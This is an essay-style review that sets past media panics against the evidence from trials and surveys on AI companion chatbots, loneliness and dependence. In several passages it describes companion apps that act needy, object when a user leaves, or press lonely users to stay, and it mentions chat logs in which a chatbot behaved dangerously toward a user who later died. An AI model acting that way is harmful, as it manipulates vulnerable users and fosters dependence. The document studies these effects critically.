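Patricia Pulling led the campaign that followed. Her teenage son died by suicide in June 1982, and she blamed a curse placed on his character during a game at school, though classmates who were there denied that it happened. A court dismissed her suit against the school's principal in 1983. Around that time she founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons (BADD). In 1985, BADD and a group opposed to television violence asked the US government for warning labels on the game. Their petition listed nine cases, but in three of them the parents said the game had nothing to do with their child's death. The product safety regulator rejected the request.

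The press was mostly on Pulling's side. Cardwell, who was on the players' side, counted 111 news agency stories about role-playing games between 1979 and 1992 and classed 80 as hostile and three as favourable. The game's publisher rarely defended it, so players did. In 1988 two of them started the Committee for the Advancement of Role-Playing Games. Its members at first assumed that some of the stories must be true, and hoped to find what made the game dangerous and remove it. After several years they decided that nothing in the game was dangerous.

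The best-known defender was Michael Stackpole, a novelist who also designed role-playing games and so had a financial interest in defending them. In *The Pulling Report*, Stackpole (1990) compared BADD's leaflets with their sources. Pulling had cut up and rearranged a newspaper story so that it ended with a police chief blaming the games. She had also reprinted only part of an article about her son, leaving out a classmate who said he had "a lot of problems anyway that weren't associated with the game". When a reporter asked how she knew that 8 per cent of people around Richmond, Virginia, were involved in Satanism, she said she had added 4 per cent of the teenagers to 4 per cent of the adults, although that would be only 4 per cent of the two groups combined.

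BADD also gave police officers a questionnaire for interviewing players. Many of the expected answers it supplied were wrong, and a companion document warned that young Satanists would lie to protect their group, so a truthful player could sound like a liar. Chatbot users face a milder version of this problem when critics treat their denial that they are deluded as a sign of delusion.

### Counting deaths

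Stackpole's most useful argument, in *Game Hysteria and the Truth* (1989), is about base rates, meaning how often something happens anyway. He took the figure of four million players from Pulling's own book. Between 1975 and 1980, the yearly suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 ranged from 11.7 to 12.8 per 100,000. At the same rate, 468 to 512 players would take their own lives each year even if the game had no effect. Pulling had listed 125 deaths by 1987, and only about half were suicides.

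The calculation shows that a list of dead players is no evidence against the game. Stackpole also took the figures to suggest that players were safer than other young people. That does not follow, because Pulling's list contained only the cases she had heard of, and nobody had counted the rest. The number of players is also uncertain. Cardwell expected at least 1,060 suicides a year among players, more than twice Stackpole's figure. Cardwell's figure would require about a fifth of young Americans to have been playing.

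A proper test of the claim would compare the suicide rate of players with that of similar people who did not play. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that suicide is so rare that only the largest studies of it are feasible.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. De Freitas reports 28 million active users for Character.AI. If they died by suicide at a rate of about 12 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 3,400 deaths annually even if the app contributed to none of them. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but even a few hundred deaths could not by themselves show that the app raises the risk.

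But lawyers in the chatbot cases can often read what the program wrote to the person who died, whereas Pulling had only an alleged curse that witnesses denied. These logs can show that a product behaved dangerously, which is inexcusable whatever the base rate, but they cannot show whether the person would otherwise have lived.

### Comics and violent video games

The distinguished psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had earlier accused comics of leading children into crime. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) helped to prompt Senate hearings and the industry's decision to censor itself. In 2012 the library scholar Carol Tilley published a paper comparing the book with Wertham's files. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* reports that he had presented one fifteen-year-old's remarks as if they came from five boys, and had left out the boy's comment that films taught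 him about robbery. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he had never met, without mentioning her gang or her reading disability. Tilley told Boing Boing (2013) that some of his evidence was unaltered. Her findings discredit Wertham's case but do not show that comics were harmless. She also found about 200 letters from children to the Senate committee defending comics, some of which pointed out that Shakespeare's plays also contain murders.

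Violent video games have had far more research, but researchers still disagree about what it shows. They usually express the link between gaming and aggression as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. The psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled the available studies in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010) and called violent games a "causal risk factor" for aggression. They put the effect on aggressive behaviour at 0.21 in experiments, which usually measure aggression just after a short session of play. Christopher Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and teenagers in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015) and found a correlation of 0.06, which he considered minimal.

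One reason for the gap is publication bias. Journals are more likely to print experiments that find an effect, so the published experiments together exaggerate it. Joseph Hilgard and two colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data and estimated that the short-term effect was at most 0.15 and possibly as low as 0.02, as Hilgard explained on the blog Crystal Prison Zone (2017). On one of their estimates, an experiment would need 960 people to have a good chance of detecting the effect, but four in five of the supposedly best experiments had fewer than 140. Anderson's side accepted that selective publication had distorted the record but thought the exaggeration was modest.

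Researchers can also find an effect by trying several ways of measuring aggression and reporting the one that shows it. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, prevented this by publishing their method before collecting the data. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which games they played, used official ratings to decide which were violent, and had a parent or carer rate each teenager's behaviour. They found a correlation of 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10, although earlier surveys had led them to expect 0.21.

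They admit that they could have told a different story, because teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time gaming were also more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.25. A team that had not committed itself in advance might have made that the headline. One weakness of the study is that its result of 0.01 is adjusted for how aggressive the teenagers said they were in general. If years of violent games had made some of them more aggressive, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect being studied. Without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, which is still small.

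Studies that follow the same children over time give similar figures. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, combined 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people and found an effect of 0.059 overall and 0.012 in the better-designed studies. If the effect built up over the years, it should have been larger in longer studies, but it was not.

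Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, who compared three of the rival analyses, thought the two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they found "consistent, but small, detrimental effects" and a continuing dispute about how large an effect must be to matter. In June 2026, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel were still defending an earlier study against critics in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*.

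In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent games to minors, ruling that games, like books and films, are protected speech. A comic-book defence fund had told the judges in a brief, quoted in a summary from Oxford University Press, that the ban was the latest in a "long history of moral panics". Justice Scalia, writing for the court, recalled the fears about cheap nineteenth-century novels. He wrote that Dante is more edifying than the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*, but that the constitution makes no such distinction.

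The decision rested on free speech, so it supports the view that such alarm is moral panic less strongly than it appears to. The New Atlantis (2011) notes that even the seven judges who voted against the ban disagreed about whether video games differ in kind from books and films. People now ask the same question about chatbots.

### Gaming disorder

The World Health Organization consulted experts for four years before it put gaming disorder into ICD-11, the latest version of its manual of diseases. According to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, many psychiatrists and addiction specialists welcomed the diagnosis, while the games industry and some academics objected. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* reports that these academics thought the evidence too thin, doubted the parallel with gambling, and feared that doctors would treat ordinary teenage behaviour as an illness. Much of the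 research relied on surveys of mostly healthy people, and few studies examined patients.

The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, lists a similar condition only as a subject for further study. A diagnosis requires five of nine signs and serious distress or impairment. One sign is playing to escape bad feelings, but *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* cites research in which players both with and without the disorder reported this. The WHO's definition, in ICD-11, is narrower. In *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, de Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026) applied both definitions to young Swiss men and found fewer cases under ICD-11, though possibly more severe ones.

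A diagnosis modelled on the DSM-5 criteria for gaming would suit chatbots badly. People use AI companions for comfort when they feel low, so nearly every user would answer yes to a question about escaping bad feelings. But even if the critics' doubts about the checklist are justified, some people do lose control of their gaming and suffer for it. A society can overreact to a pastime and still neglect the minority it harms.

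### Social media

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Smartphones moved much of teenagers' social life online between about 2010 and 2015, and depression and self-harm rose over the same period, especially among girls. Haidt concludes that the move online caused much of the rise.

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, replied in *Nature* that the evidence does not support this. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found small and mixed ones or none. Where studies did find a link over time, it often suggested that young people with existing problems used the platforms more or differently. Some of the best-known evidence came from Orben and Przybylski, who reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being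 among more than 350,000 adolescents surveyed. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the same as Ferguson found for video games and aggression.

Haidt objects that this figure lumps social media together with television and games, and girls together with boys. He argues that the link is much stronger for girls who use social media heavily, and that studies of individuals miss harm to the whole group. A girl who gives up Instagram on her own loses touch with friends who stay, so she may feel no better, even if they would all be happier if they left together. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers can rarely find a comparable group of teenagers who all went without social media.

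Age limits may eventually help researchers learn how social media affects teenagers. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025, though researchers will have to allow for children who get round the ban and for other changes over the same period. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* mentions that American parents have also sued platforms. But courts decide whether a company wronged a particular family, so their verdicts cannot settle what social media does to teenagers in general.

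According to Duball, in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, senators are nonetheless hurrying to regulate chatbots, partly because they feel they failed on social media. Senator Chris Coons warned that with AI they had "even less time to do an effective job at reining it in".

This reasoning depends on social media having done the damage Haidt describes, which Odgers, Orben and Przybylski dispute. Their criticism does not apply to a more modest version of the argument, since even a lawmaker who is unsure whether social media harmed children can regret that nobody studied it properly while it was still easy to change.

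### The reference class problem

Sceptics who compare chatbots to novels and senators who compare them to social media are both predicting a new case from old ones, and they reach opposite conclusions because they chose different old cases. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own record, and the records don't determine which group to use. An insurer faces this problem when a new customer is both a young man and a trained ambulance driver, because young men have many accidents and trained ambulance drivers may have few.

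Companion apps worry parents as a new medium, much as radio thrillers once did. Like social media, they also earn more when people stay longer. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar quoted by UC Davis, prefers to compare AI with the car, a plainly dangerous machine that lawmakers were slow to control. In 1930 only 15 American states required a driving test.

People tend to pick the comparison that supports what they already want to do. It is better to ask how the feared harm would come about and then look for past cases in which it could have come about in the same way. Cars kill by collision, so their history is little help in understanding loneliness, though it does show how long safety rules can take. *Dungeons & Dragons* is a poor guide to whether a program can talk someone into self-harm, because its rulebook could not respond to players.

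The false alarms over novels, comics, radio and television may also amount to little more than one independent precedent. The later critics often repeated the earlier ones, and all four media deliver finished stories to an audience.

### Fears that look foolish now

Orben remarks that people today find past technology panics amusing. This suggests that the examples may be a biased sample. People who list old panics tend to choose fears that now seem silly, such as the fear that novels cause flatulence. They seldom include fears that proved right, because people remember those as discoveries.

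Cigarettes, for example, were deadly even though many of the early campaigners' arguments against them were bad. More than a dozen American states banned their sale between the 1890s and the 1920s, largely on moral grounds, and all had lifted their bans by the end of the 1920s. Scientists established the link with lung cancer some decades later.

A fear can also fade without anyone testing it properly, as the fear of radio thrillers did. Nobody would know if those programmes had made a few thousand children sleep badly for years.

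People who favour regulation have the opposite bias. They remember the warnings that companies ignored and forget the many denounced products that turned out to be fine. A fair count would start with a list of new media, chosen regardless of whether anyone panicked about them, and then check whether each caused alarm and whether it did harm.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weight to give a record of false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 products have each caused public alarm, and 100 of them are harmful, meaning that each leaves at least one regular user in a hundred clearly worse off. Someone who knows only that companion apps belong to this group should put the chance that they are harmful at 10 per cent.

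Now suppose researchers find that companion apps press lonely users to stay, and that they would find the same of 80 per cent of harmful products and 20 per cent of harmless ones. That is 80 of the 100 harmful products and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, or 260 in all. Since 80 of those 260 are harmful, the chance that companion apps are harmful rises from 10 to 31 per cent.

The result depends on the starting figure, which reflects how far the old cases resemble the new one, and on how strongly the evidence separates harmful products from harmless ones:

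| Chance of harm before the evidence | Evidence twice as likely if harmful | Evidence four times as likely if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 46 per cent | 63 per cent |

The estimate depends partly on how relevant the past false alarms are. A person who thinks they are a close match starts with a 10 per cent chance of harm and ends at 31, while one who finds them less relevant might start at 30 and end at 63 on the same evidence. Even the first person is left with a nearly one in three chance of harm. Evidence can also lower the estimate. If a large, careful trial found no harm, and that finding were four times as likely for a harmless product as for a harmful one, the first person's original 10 per cent would drop to about 3.

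All 1,000 products in this example caused alarm, so alarm cannot be used to distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If people panic about harmful and harmless media alike, their panic is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

### Which past cases are good guides to chatbots

An earlier medium is a good guide to companion apps if it could have caused the same harm in the same way, if it had similar users and a similar business model, and if researchers established its effects. No earlier medium meets all four conditions, but several are useful for particular questions.

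| Feared effect of AI companions | Most useful past case | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep and neglected schoolwork | Television and video games | A companion can object when the user leaves |
| Loss of control over use | Gaming disorder | Players want to win or progress; companion users often want comfort |
| Design that holds attention for profit | Social media | Users stay on social media partly because their friends are there |
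| Encouragement of suicide | None is close | Stories and songs cannot respond to a suicidal person |
| Shame and false accusations | *Dungeons & Dragons* | Players had a group of friends who shared the hobby |

The social media trap Haidt describes, in which nobody can leave because everyone else is there, hardly applies to a private chatbot companion, so a user who wants to stop should find it easier in that respect. But Stackpole's defence of role-playing games rested partly on the other players, who gave a troubled player company and might notice if his behaviour changed. Someone who spends the evening alone with a chatbot may have nobody in the room to notice.

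## What studies show about harm and benefit

The history of other media can suggest which harms to look for in chatbots, but only studies of chatbots can show whether those harms occur. The main difficulty, as with radio and television, is that lonely people may seek out chatbots, so chatbots may not be the cause of their users' loneliness. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning participants to groups at random.

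A randomized trial measures only the effect of what researchers assign at random. If they give half the participants a cheerful chatbot and the other half a gloomy one, they can learn whether cheerfulness matters, but not whether the participants would have been better off without a chatbot. The two largest trials so far have this limitation.

### Companions compared with other activities

The best evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that a session with a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Participants who used the companion daily for a week kept getting relief, but it did not build up from day to day.

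In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues ran a longer comparison with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted every day with another new student picked at random. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team had designed on principles from relationship science, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to The Star's *Lonely?*, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and by about 2 per cent in each of the other two groups. Li says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had expected the chatbot to help as much as the student.

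De Freitas objects that the students with a human partner had briefly met that person face to face, and that the chatbot, Sam, may not have remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it could have been a poor stand-in for a commercial companion. The objection about meeting in person is weaker, because the chance of running into someone again, or of meeting their friends, is part of what a person offers and a chatbot doesn't.

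Li suspects that what was missing was reciprocity, since a user gets support from a chatbot but "you never have the chance to give something back". Many commercial companions do act as if they need the user. If Li is right, a needier chatbot might relieve loneliness better, but the trial did not test this, and critics call such neediness manipulative.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) paid 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app that people can download, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. At the end, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in social health, a score based on how people feel about their friends, family and community.

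After one week and again after two, the Replika users rated their desire for company, support or someone to talk to about half a point higher on a five-point scale than the other participants did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be good news, but the questions did not specify people.

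Four weeks after the trial, 62 per cent of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while only 22 per cent of the Replika users had kept using Replika. So the games were more habit-forming than the companion, at least among people who had not sought out either. This is fair evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion gets hooked, but much weaker evidence about people who download one because they are lonely.

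In the trial, participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Yet they scored no better on social health than participants who thought of it as a machine. Either the scale missed a real improvement, or the first group was mistaken about what the chatbot had done for them.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to reliably detect small effects. With about 78 people in each group, it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) pooled seven trials of various technologies for reducing loneliness, with 580 participants in total. The average benefit was 0.21 standard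 deviations, with a margin of error running from a benefit of 0.59 to a harm of 0.17. If Replika helped or harmed people by 0.21 standard deviations, a trial with 155 participants would probably miss it.

De Freitas describes one longer study that did find a benefit. Over six weeks, students with a wellness-oriented companion reported less loneliness and better wellbeing than students who received nothing. But nearly any new activity can seem helpful when compared with no activity, partly because people expect it to help. Comparing the companion with word games or journaling would be a stricter test.

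### Chatbots compared with other chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

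Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. All of them used ChatGPT, with no chatbot-free group for comparison, so the chatbot, the holidays or the weather could have caused these changes.

The differences between randomly assigned groups were very small. People who used voice finished 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 or 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who discussed personal matters finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

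Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the calculation assumes that everyone talked for the same length of time. But people talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 minutes when typing. Adjusting for time may therefore remove part of the voice's effect.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for how they had started. The researchers did not assign anyone to longer use, so this is a correlation even though the data come from a trial. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28, which is still modest compared with what some companion users report.

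A British trial controlled the feature that worries critics most, how strongly the chatbot encourages a relationship. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues explain in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* how they adjusted Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with joking, confiding in the user and claiming to have feelings. Adding some of this pattern while the model writes makes it friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model colder. By setting the amount precisely, they made five versions, from very cold to very friendly.

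The researchers then had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, and to use a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

People found the friendly versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, users of the friendly versions grew more attached. They were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly over the month. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, while the friendliest put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already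 fairly close to the moderate level of friendliness.

The trial's friendly chatbots improved users' mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but after four weeks the estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect of friendliness over a month, but it could not rule out an effect of using chatbots at all, because the cold versions were chatbots too.

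Kirk and colleagues also found that people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They then compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. Participants who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off than this group, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

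The most worrying result is that about 23 per cent of participants grew sadder at parting from the chatbot over the month while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as an early sign of dependence. It was more common with the friendly versions, with one additional case for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11.

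Sadness rose mainly in the final week, though, when everyone was about to lose the model. Some of these people may have been sorry that something was ending, even if they no longer enjoyed using the model.

### Why short and long trials disagree

Kirk and colleagues found both a lift in mood and no lasting benefit among the same participants, so the disagreement between trials need not mean that one of them is wrong. Much depends on when researchers ask and what they compare the chatbot with:

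| Trial | Comparison | Time of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and co-authors | A stranger, YouTube, a journal or an assistant | Around each session | Relief similar to a stranger's and greater than the rest |
| Li and colleagues | A fellow student or a journal | After two weeks | Loneliness down 9 per cent with a student, 2 per cent with the chatbot or journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Over three weeks | No difference in loneliness |
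| Fang and colleagues | Other forms of ChatGPT | After four weeks | Differences in loneliness of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the model | After each session and after four weeks | Mood up 2.5 points out of 100, emotional health unchanged |

Asking people about loneliness right after a conversation with a chatbot measures a passing feeling. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them at that point. The long trials mostly used questionnaires about a person's life, with statements such as "There is no one I can turn to". An evening with a companion chatbot can make someone feel less lonely without changing their answers to such a questionnaire.

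Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a similar split among 467 people who used AI socially. Those with the deepest bonds were much more likely to say that the relationship made them feel close and cared for, but they differed little from the others in loneliness. The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show causation, but it suggests that a user can be right that her companion makes her feel cared for and still be about as lonely as before.

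In the British trial, the mood benefit of the friendly versions shrank with repeated use, so a single-session experiment measures the benefit when it is largest. Such an experiment also cannot show whether time with a chatbot gradually replaces time with people, which is the harm critics fear most. Folk, one of Li's co-authors, compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant at the time but less nourishing than company.

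### Following users for a year

Nobody has run a randomised trial of companions that lasts a year, so evidence on long-term use comes from people who chose to use them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. An earlier cross-sectional study by some of the same researchers had found lower wellbeing among intensive users. The follow-up could at least show whether the intensive use or the lower wellbeing came first.

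People who used Character.AI intensively at the start of the study were more likely to be using it intensively a year later, and also to be using it more for companionship. Intensive users at the follow-up had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the start. But the use people reported at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The only significant link between early use and later wellbeing was indirect, through continued use, and it was tiny. Someone one standard deviation above the average in early intensity would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on later wellbeing.

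Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who did not, which explains part of the drop in average life satisfaction from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated from the original survey how likely each person was to return. They then added a term based on that likelihood to their later calculations, to account for differences between people who returned and those who did not.

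The correction for dropout works best when some fact affects whether people return but has no separate effect on how they are doing. The most likely candidate here is the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, since people who had completed many were much more likely to return. But people who fill in many surveys at home may also see fewer friends, in which case the correction could introduce its own error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove every bias.

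They also tested whether companions do harm by replacing human contact. At the follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives an effect on wellbeing of about −0.02 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that less contact with people "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but their figures support this only weakly. After they adjusted for contact with people, an association of −0.06 remained between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing, three times as large as the part explained by contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but this does not rule out a real one.

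The order of events is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people only in the second survey. Some users may have seen less of their friends because of the chatbot, while others may have turned to it after losing touch with friends or moving to a new city. The team would need at least one more survey to begin to distinguish these cases.

A larger study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each lead to the other. Folk and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for a year. The Star reports that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and people who increased their use tended to feel lonelier afterwards. Although the researchers tracked major events such as a breakup or a move, Folk warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives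 could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to approximate an experiment using old Reddit posts. They found people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything those people posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared on a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

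The team matched 1,984 Replika users with similar people in each of three comparison groups, based on how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress they had already expressed. Software classified posts by whether they expressed loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and so on. The team then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among the Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. The last column gives the range of results across the three comparisons.

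| Language in posts | Average change, Replika users | Average change, comparison groups | Difference-in-differences estimate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.47 to −0.30 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.19 to −0.10 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| Depression | +0.08 | −0.04 to +0.18 | 1.28 to 1.83 |
| Anxiety | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.33 | 0.28 to 0.68 |

Yuan and colleagues report marked increases in loneliness and suicidal language among Replika users relative to the comparison groups. However, the gap in loneliness arose almost entirely because lonely language fell in the comparison groups, while it barely changed among the Replika users. The matching may explain this fall. To match a distressed Replika user, the team needed ordinary Reddit users who had also been writing in a distressed way. Some of them may have been only temporarily distressed, and would be likely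 to recover whether or not the Replika users did.

Suicidal language rose among Replika users, and that deserves more attention. But the study dates the start of use from a person's first post on a Replika forum, and people may post there because something has gone wrong. It also identified users from forum posts that began in January 2023, a month before Replika's maker removed erotic role-play and left many users grieving. Some of the distress may have come from losing the companion they knew, which would still be a harm, though a different one.

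More encouragingly, Replika users also wrote more about other people in their posts than the comparison groups did. In the team's 18 interviews, users described emotional support and practice for real conversations, but also withdrawal and over-reliance. Other benefits are supported only by users' own accounts. For example, De Freitas cites a study in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. That would be a large benefit even if only a fraction of them are right, but nobody can check what they would have done without the app.

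### Whether the studies show attachment or addiction

Researchers have measured bonds with chatbots more often than they have established what kind of bonds these are. In a 2026 critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Impram, Szabo and colleagues found that none demonstrated attachment in the strict sense or a distinct addiction to chatbots. This fits Khan and Blagrove's complaint that liking, trust and frequent use are not enough to establish an attachment.

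The review covers only twelve studies, and a study that does not test for a secure base or for loss of control cannot show that either is absent. The review's conclusion describes what researchers have demonstrated so far, so it does not refute a user who says she cannot stop.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) already treat chatbot addiction as real. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they divide it into escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users become absorbed in pursuing one question after another. The division is useful because somebody who stays up all night building a fantasy world may need different help from somebody who cannot bear to leave a companion. But sorting cases into types does not establish that they are cases of addiction. For that, researchers would have to show loss of control, serious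 damage to people's lives, and that a chatbot adds something to problems clinicians already recognise, such as depression or compulsive internet use.

The trials offer only hints about addiction. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using Replika once the payments ended, which is not how addicts behave. Kirk and colleagues found that a minority wanted the chatbot more while enjoying it less, a combination addiction researchers look for. But Kirk's team did not diagnose anyone, and they caution that severe dependence involves continuing despite harm.

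### Average effects and who fares worse

Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day over two to four weeks appears to have a small average effect on adults' loneliness and wellbeing, and possibly none. This is evidence against the claim that companions are bad for most people who try them, and equally against companies' claims that they cure loneliness. We can't infer much from it about someone who spends three hours a night with a companion for two years. Studies of volunteers may also miss users who hide their attachment.

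Even when the average effect is near zero, a minority can do badly, and the trials' findings differ on who those people might be. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people ended up lonelier if they became attached to others easily or tended to avoid their own emotions. Those who had used companion apps before, and those who trusted ChatGPT more, became more dependent on it. But in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 31 Replika users with signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems, did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the 47 others. With so few people, this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

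Fang and colleagues describe their findings about individuals as exploratory. They examined many traits, and with enough traits, some will appear to matter by chance. One result stands out because the researchers assigned the voices at random. People who talked to a voice of the opposite sex finished lonelier and more dependent, by 0.17 and 0.16 points, which are larger than the differences between voice and text. The team had not planned to test this, so someone should repeat it before any company redesigns its voices.

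In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and argue that intimacy with a companion depends on the user's age and attachment style. If so, researchers may keep getting different results because they recruit different people. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about 40 years old, while Li and colleagues studied new students.

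### What nobody knows about minors

The participants in these trials were adults or university students. The Character.AI follow-up also excluded anyone under 18, although the public argument is largely about children using that app. The deaths that started the argument do not show how other young users fare.

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, 52 per cent used AI companions at least a few times a month. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. Nobody knows whether those teenagers would otherwise have told a parent, a friend or no one, and whether the companion helped them depends largely on that.

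Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible to a companion that acts hurt, because they are highly sensitive to other people's feelings before they have much control over their impulses. A fourteen-year-old is also still learning how to quarrel and make up, whereas most of the adults in these trials had years of practice. But a shy teenager might gain more than an adult from a safe place to rehearse a conversation. Both ideas are plausible, but the trials on adults don't provide evidence for either.

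### A trial that could decide the matter

A better trial would recruit people who already want a companion, since they are the people the products affect. It would assign each participant to a commercial companion, the same companion without messages urging users to stay, regular conversation with a person, or a waiting list. Comparing the companion groups with the waiting list would show whether a companion is better than going without, and comparing the two companions would show whether any harm comes from the design.

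A study of the harms and benefits of companion chatbots would need to last at least six months, preferably a year, without limiting how long people talk to them. Researchers would measure loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people every few weeks to see which changed first. They would keep measuring after people stopped using the chatbot, and would try hard to trace anyone who dropped out.

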